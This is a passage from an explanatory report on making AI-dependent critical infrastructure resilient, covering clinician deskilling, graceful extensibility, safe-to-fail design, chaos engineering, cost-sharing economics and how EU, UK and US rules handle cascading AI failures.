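Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the fall reflects lost skill, a few months of using AI were enough to cause it.

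However, the study was observational, involved only 19 doctors and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed or seen different patients. The last row of the table also suggests that something besides skill may have changed, because doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had earlier found without it, although AI should help them find more. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment could not account for every other difference.

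A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others not to, then ask all of them to work without it. Operators don't need to wait for that result to schedule practice. A utility whose staff ran the pumps by hand one night a month would give up only about 3% of the savings from its AI controller, and it would find out whether the manual controls still worked.

### Woods's graceful extensibility

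A ladder of reduced modes helps only in situations that somebody anticipated. For other situations, David Woods, who was worried about organisations cutting cross-checks before the outages of November 2026, has a theory of graceful extensibility, which is a system's ability to stretch its capacity when a surprise pushes it past its limits. The opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at the limit.

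In Woods's account, every unit, whether a team, a hospital or a computer service, can handle only a limited range of situations, and surprises will eventually push it towards the edge of that range. Its ability to cope then depends on how much room it has left to respond, which Woods calls its capacity for manoeuvre. A unit that is running out of this capacity needs help from its neighbours, which must be willing to give up some of their own to provide it.

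When extra capacity takes time to add, work on it has to start before the existing capacity runs out. Suppose an emergency department has 20 beds and 17 patients, the number of patients rises by one an hour, and opening another ward takes three hours. If the staff start now, the ward opens just as the last bed fills, but if they wait until the department is full, new patients will have no beds for three hours. A manager who checks only whether everyone has a bed would see no reason to act at 17 patients. Woods would have the manager watch how fast the free beds are running out.

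This differs from graceful degradation because nobody has to know in advance why the patients are coming. It does require spare capacity, and staff must have the authority to open a ward before the department is full, even though on some nights the ward will not be needed.

AI could help by noticing the trend early, or it could use up the spare capacity. A scheduling program that fills every bed and shift would look efficient until something unexpected happened. An automated system can also hide the problem by compensating for it, as an autopilot does when it holds a damaged aircraft level until it can no longer compensate and hands over to the pilot. A useful AI controller would therefore report how close it is to its limits as well as whether it is meeting its targets.

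The theory draws mainly on case studies of organisations under pressure. These show well how people coped, but researchers usually choose the cases after they know the outcome, which makes it easy to infer a hospital's capacity to extend from whether it managed. A fair test would have to measure that capacity before the surprise.

### Infrastructure that is safe to fail

Mikhail Chester, an engineer at Arizona State University, and his colleagues study how to design physical infrastructure to handle surprises. Traditional "fail-safe" design tries to make failure very unlikely, while "safe-to-fail" design assumes that failure will happen eventually and aims to limit the harm.

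A flood wall shows why the assumption is reasonable. If a wall has a 1% chance of being overtopped each year, the chance that this will happen at least once in 30 years is 26%, and climate change could raise it. Scottsdale, Arizona, built a long strip of parks and golf courses along Indian Bend Wash instead of a concrete flood channel. When the wash floods, the city loses the use of the parks for a while.

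The extreme floods of July 2021 give some support for this approach. The Dutch had already widened parts of the river Meuse and lowered its flood plains. Nobody in the Netherlands died, while more than 200 people died in Germany and Belgium. The comparison is rough, because the places with the most deaths had heavier rain and steeper valleys.

The invented town could make its pump controller safe to fail by moving the town's outlet pipe to a quarter of the way up the tank and keeping the hospital's at the bottom. The last 500 cubic metres would then be reserved for the hospital, enough for 25 hours at 20 cubic metres an hour. This reserve would work after a stuck sensor, a bad update or an attack, without a program having to detect the problem first.

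The rest of the town would lose its water sooner, though. Yeowon Kim, Chester and colleagues (2019) call this the "infrastructure trolley problem", because a safe-to-fail design requires somebody to decide in advance who will bear the loss. It is easy to decide to protect a hospital, but much harder to choose which neighbourhood should flood.

### Breaking things on purpose

Chaos engineering is the practice of causing faults deliberately in a running system to find out how it responds. Netflix made it popular with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off its servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. A typical experiment has these steps:

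1. Choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos that start each second.
2. Predict that it will stay normal despite a particular fault.
3. Cause the fault for a small group of users and compare them with a similar group.
4. Stop at once if the measure falls too far, then fix whatever went wrong.

For an AI service with a million users, engineers could block the model for 1% of them and check that a simpler program takes over. If the simpler program fails and the experiment stops automatically after two minutes, users lose about 330 hours of service in total. If nobody tests the simpler program and it fails during a real one-hour outage, they lose a million hours. The benefit depends on the automatic stop, so the engineers should test the stop first.

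On 20 September 2015, a failure of Amazon's DynamoDB database disrupted many online services. Netflix, which had rehearsed moving all its traffic out of one of Amazon's regions, reported only a brief problem. This is encouraging, but it is one company's account of one outage, and Netflix had also spent heavily on spare capacity in other regions.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows the benefit and a limit of such drills. A command issued during routine maintenance disconnected all the company's data centres from one another and from the internet. Engineers said their drills had taught them how to restore services without overloading them, but they had never rehearsed the loss of the whole network. Chaos engineering tests only the faults that people think to cause, although the tests often reveal other faults that nobody had thought of.

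Testing can also start an outage. Workday's engineers were checking a recovery site rather than running a chaos experiment, but their case shows that a check on a safeguard can reach live data. Deliberate faults are much less acceptable in a water plant than in a video service, because the people affected can't just try again later. An operator of physical equipment would usually do better to feed false readings to an AI controller in a simulator and let staff practise taking over from it there. Sharma and Pursiainen also recommend simulation and exercises, though a simulator contains only the surprises its designers put into it.

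### Measuring resilience

Engineers often measure resilience, which critics call too vague to manage, by how much service people lose between the start of a disturbance and full recovery. If service falls to 40% of normal for five hours, the loss is 0.6 × 5 = 3 hours of full service. A complete stop for three hours gives the same loss, but a hospital with some water for five hours is in a very different position from one with none for three. The measure also describes only the disturbance that happened, and a system that recovered well from a storm may recover badly from a software fault.

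Eigner and colleagues list measuring and monitoring AI resilience as an open research problem. Ordinary accuracy scores don't capture resilience because they describe performance on one set of test data, not under attack or as conditions change. Operators can still measure parts of it, such as how long a manual takeover takes, how many sites staff can run by hand at once and how often a backup starts when tested. A bad result on any of these is a clear warning, although good results on all of them would not prove that the operator could handle a surprise.

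A more political criticism is that talk of resilience can excuse weak prevention. If outages are certain, as Kerravala argues, a supplier may find it easier to tell customers to prepare for them than to spend more on testing. Suppose another level sensor would cost the invented utility $5,000, while a water tank on the hospital roof would cost the hospital $200,000. The sensor is the cheaper way to prevent this failure, but the utility might prefer to recommend the tank if it doesn't pay for the hospital's losses.

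The hospital may still need the tank, because a sensor won't help if a main bursts. But the tank should supplement the sensor rather than replace it, especially where the first failure could do irreversible harm.

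## Rules for risks that no single operator can see

A water utility may reasonably decline to pay for a sensor that would mainly protect a hospital. Engineering can't fix this mismatch between who pays and who benefits, so some governments have written rules about it.

### Who pays for resilience

Suppose a second supply line would cost the utility $100,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 4% to 1%. A failure costs the utility $1 million and the rest of the town $19 million. On average, the line would save the utility 3% of $1 million, or $30,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the utility won't build it. The town as a whole, including the utility, would save 3% of $20 million, or $600,000 a year, which is six times the line's cost. The utility bears a twentieth of the total loss and would have to bear at least a sixth for the line to be worth building.

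Courts could raise that share by awarding damages, but damages work poorly for tail risks because a company can't lose more than it owns. A supplier worth $50 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $5 billion failure than a $50 million one.

The value of protection can also depend on the neighbours, as Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal showed in 2003. Suppose two connected utilities would each lose $1 million in a failure. An unprotected utility has a 10% chance each year of failing through its own fault, and a separate 10% chance of passing a failure to its neighbour. Protection costs $95,000 a year and stops both, but doesn't keep out failures from next door. Each utility's average yearly cost is then:

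| | Neighbour protected | Neighbour unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Utility protected | $95,000 | $195,000 |
| Utility unprotected | $100,000 | $190,000 |

If neither operator has protection, neither gains by buying it alone. A rule requiring both to buy it would halve their costs, and neither would then have a reason to drop it.

### Suppliers of suppliers

An operator that wants to pay for resilience may not know what to buy, because it can't always see whether its suppliers depend on the same company. Suppose a hospital uses two AI developers so that one can cover for the other. Each developer rents its computing from one of four data-centre companies and doesn't say which. If each developer picked at random, there is a 25% chance that they picked the same one. Suppose also that each data-centre company is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. If the hospital assumes that its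 developers use different companies, it might expect to lose both services 0.01% of the time. The chance of a shared company raises that figure to 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.01%, or about 0.26%, which is 26 times as high.

A hospital can ask a developer for a list of its suppliers, but the developer may refuse to answer or may not know whom those suppliers rely on. A regulator that collected every developer's list could see which suppliers they share.

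Many companies are still working out how to govern their own AI. The research organisation RAND cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that were already expanding their use of AI. Only one in five said it had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

### Acting early

Kolt and colleagues propose that governments intervene early and at scale, keep their rules adaptable, and accept less evidence before acting. Regulators who wait have better information, but their action may achieve less, just as closing a border does little once a disease has crossed it. For example, a regulator might have to restrict a flawed automated trading tool at every firm that uses it, before most of the losses occur. Kolt and colleagues doubt that people can check AI by hand on that scale, so they think automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings.

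But a sudden intervention can itself cause a failure. If a regulator ordered thirty towns to switch off the same pump controller immediately, the towns would have too few people to run the pumps by hand. The precautions against the PHP flaws disrupted websites even though no mass attack followed.

The comparison with disease also fits some failures better than others. An epidemic gives some warning as it grows, but Google's faulty policy record reached every region within seconds. Early action against a common-cause failure like that has to come before release, which supports compulsory staged rollouts more than emergency powers.

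### Rules that change with the evidence

Kolt and colleagues take their second proposal from environmental management, where regulators revise rules as results come in but keep the same overall goals. Several AI frameworks already allow for revision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary risk framework a "living document", and the EU can amend parts of its AI Act without passing a new law. But none of the frameworks that Kolt and colleagues examined specifies what information should lead to a change. They see some merit in leaving this open, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail.

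If no one specifies what evidence would justify changing a rule, it may be changed because of politics or missed deadlines. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were late. Neither change was based on a new measurement of risk. Frequent changes are also difficult for utilities, which buy equipment that lasts for decades.

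It is also difficult to specify what evidence should trigger stricter rules. Waiting until AI has detectably increased the number of major outages would mean acting very late, since a modest increase can take years to detect. A regulator could instead track measures that change sooner, such as the share of utilities using the same controller, or λ as estimated from small incidents. These measures indicate danger only indirectly, and companies could learn to improve them without becoming safer.

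### How much evidence is enough

On thresholds, Kolt and colleagues recommend "satisficing", or making a good-enough decision from incomplete information. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, without waiting for the final results. This is close to the precautionary principle, which can require people to prove a risky activity safe before they undertake it. Critics say the principle fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up too many of the gains from new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that when harm spreads exponentially, losses from delay multiply, while losses from acting early often only add up.

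An example with invented numbers shows when this reply works. Suppose a suspected flaw in an AI tool affects four utilities and, if real, will cost each of them $1 million. Restricting the tool costs $10 million whether or not the flaw is real, and finding out takes six weeks. If p is the probability that the flaw is real, acting now costs 10 + 4p million dollars on average.

If the number of affected utilities doubles every week, it will reach 256 after six weeks. Waiting costs (256 + 10)p, and acting now is cheaper when p is above 10/262, or about 4%. If the number doubles only once in the six weeks, waiting costs (8 + 10)p, and acting now is cheaper only when p is above 10/14, or about 71%.

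A regulator that acts at a 4% chance will raise about 25 false alarms for every real one, each costing $10 million. That policy could be right but very hard to defend, and companies might stop cooperating after the first few false alarms. The threshold also depends almost entirely on how fast the flaw spreads, which nobody can measure from four cases. Most small failures die out, so a regulator that always assumed exponential growth would restrict many tools unnecessarily.

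Kolt and colleagues leave setting thresholds to future work, but suggest giving a lot of weight to how closely an AI system is connected to other systems. This is sensible because a regulator can identify those connections before anything goes wrong.

### The cost of fixing things later

*Load-Bearing*, a study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends that established practices for introducing risky technology be applied to AI in critical infrastructure now, before changes become too difficult and expensive. It cites the precedent of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

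They expect AI to replace some of the staff who could otherwise step in, which would leave fewer chances to reverse a bad decision. They also think the current investment boom can fund resilience, but only for a limited time. Their recommendations are for federal and state governments and companies.

The argument for acting early depends on repairs costing more later, not on harm spreading exponentially. Data centres provide some evidence for it, since some older buildings would need years of redesign to ride through a grid fault. But a utility that acts early could pay for safeguards that suit today's models but not their replacements.

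### What the EU AI Act covers

Among permitted uses, the AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI most strictly, a category that includes safety components of critical infrastructure. The high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

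McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, gives three conditions that infrastructure AI must meet to count as high-risk:

1. It is a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
2. It helps to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
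3. Its operator is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The exemption gives private operators a reason to install AI before the deadline.

According to the European Commission's list of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI pressure sensor in a water system would be high-risk. The invented town's pump controller might not be, because it sets pump speeds and doesn't directly protect the pipes. A small town's utility also might not be a critical entity.

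The Commission also considers a program that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on a power grid. It accepts that a fault in the program could mislead traders, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt the electricity supply, but places the program outside the high-risk category because it has no direct link to the harm. Cascades consist largely of indirect links, so this test will tend to miss systems that could start one. The Commission did have to limit the category somehow, since almost any program at a power company could affect the grid indirectly.

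By contrast, an indirect link is enough to require an incident report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that suppliers of high-risk AI have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone may have died, and two if it caused a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Read literally, "irreversible" would exclude a day-long blackout that did no lasting damage. The supplier of the grid forecaster would not have to report under these rules, because its program isn't high-risk. The rules also don't require reports of near misses, although small incidents are the best data for estimating λ.

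The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Kolt and colleagues criticise the definition of that term because it covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects and so largely ignores unpredictable cascades. The full definition, which they quote only in part, also mentions a model's market reach and effects that can spread through the value chain. But it ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A small model that ran the pumps in half of Europe's towns could fall below that threshold, though the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as their number of users.

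The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models has them assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how. Each developer assigns these responsibilities within its own company, so they don't directly address failures that spread between companies.

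### Finance goes further

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for financial firms since January 2025, deals with hidden suppliers more directly. Each firm must keep a register of its technology suppliers, including important subcontractors that support critical services. Regulators combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on, and can then inspect those suppliers. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. It included none of the leading specialist AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

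The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties", which took effect in January 2025. It applies only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any.

The United States relies mostly on sector regulators. Banks must report serious computer incidents, including accidental ones, to their regulator within 36 hours. Regulators can also examine companies that provide services to banks. Grid operators must follow the N−1 rule and have a backup for their control centre, and NERC is adding standards for large data centres. The guidance from CISA and its partners on AI in operational technology is voluntary.

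The main requirements compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act (high-risk AI) | DORA | UK critical third parties | US banking and grid rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency map | No map across companies | Register of suppliers and important subcontractors | Supplier maps its own resources and supply chain | Grid planners model the network |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | Within 24 hours of discovering a major incident | As soon as practicable, to regulators and clients | 36 hours for banks |
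| Stress tests | Tests of the AI system itself | Regular tests, with simulated attacks every three years for selected firms | Yearly tests of severe scenarios | N−1 studies for the grid |
| Supplier oversight | Duties on the AI's supplier | Direct, for designated suppliers | Direct, for designated suppliers | Examination of banks' service providers |
| Fallback plans | Human oversight, and backup plans as one way to achieve robustness | Continuity plans, and exit plans for critical services | Incident playbook | Backup control centre for grid operators |

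Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a US campaign group, proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector, partly because existing frameworks don't adequately manage risks across the whole sector. CISA would lead on the sector's cybersecurity. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that choosing a lead agency could be difficult, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by an industry group, the OT Cyber Coalition, makes 18 recommendations and calls for operational resilience to become a central aim of AI security policy. It focuses mainly on attacks, so protection against accidental cascades would be a secondary benefit.

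### Which failures the rules reach

Set against the ways in which failures spread, the rules have large gaps:

| Route | Rules that reach it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Overload and retries | DORA and the UK regime, for suppliers to finance | The same suppliers' services to hospitals and other users |
| Power, communications and AI | Grid standards, and risk assessments by EU critical entities | AI that helps to run the grid it depends on |
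| Shared models and suppliers | DORA's registers, and the AI Act for the most advanced models | Smaller models that are common in one industry |
| Messages between AI agents | The AI Act, if the agents form a high-risk system | Agents that belong to several companies |
| Markets | Trading halts | Similar models that return from a halt with the same view |
| Public agencies | The AI Act, for AI that decides access to benefits | Fixed rules such as Robodebt's |

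The last gap is that the AI Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. It probably would not cover a European version of Robodebt for that reason, though it probably would cover the Dutch risk model.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations for AI agents: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. Existing law fits the first situation best, because a regulator knows whom to hold responsible. In the second, a marketplace for agents could set common rules as a condition of entry. On the open internet, an agent's owner can limit what that agent does but can't fix other people's agents.

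### The case against more rules

Existing regulators know their industries well, and another layer of rules can take staff away from safety work. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time. The burden is heaviest for small operators. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown's CSET, lists differences in resources among its findings. But a water regulator has no particular reason to know that a hospital's server room depends on mains water, so leaving everything to existing regulators works best for failures that stay within one industry.

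Rules can also make companies more alike. Under the AI Act, a system that follows an official European standard counts as complying with the matching requirements, so suppliers have a strong reason to use the same methods. If the standard test missed a fault, every product that passed could contain it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank capital rules had a similar effect by treating highly rated mortgage securities as safe, which encouraged many banks to hold them. For AI, this effect is still a prediction, because by October 2026 only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI had appeared.

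A regulator can reduce this danger by requiring a result instead of a method. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended setting minimum levels of service that infrastructure must be able to deliver. If a rule requires a hospital to have water for 24 hours after the mains fail, one town can build a tank and another can drill a well.

The most serious objection to such rules is that they may delay AI that makes infrastructure safer. Suppose AI controllers would prevent ten ordinary failures a year across a region, at $1 million each, but bring a 1% yearly chance of a shared fault that costs $500 million. On average, the controllers would save $10 million a year and lose $5 million, so delaying them by a year for a safety review costs the region the $5 million difference. If the review halves the chance of the shared fault, it saves $2.5 million a year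 and pays for itself in two years. If it finds nothing, the region doesn't recover the $5 million.

A register of suppliers avoids most of the delay caused by requiring operators to get approval before using a new system. PCAST proposed a broader national observatory to study the weaknesses of American infrastructure. Either would list the points where one failure could do the most damage. An attacker would want that list, so the regulator would have to protect it at least as well as the systems it describes.
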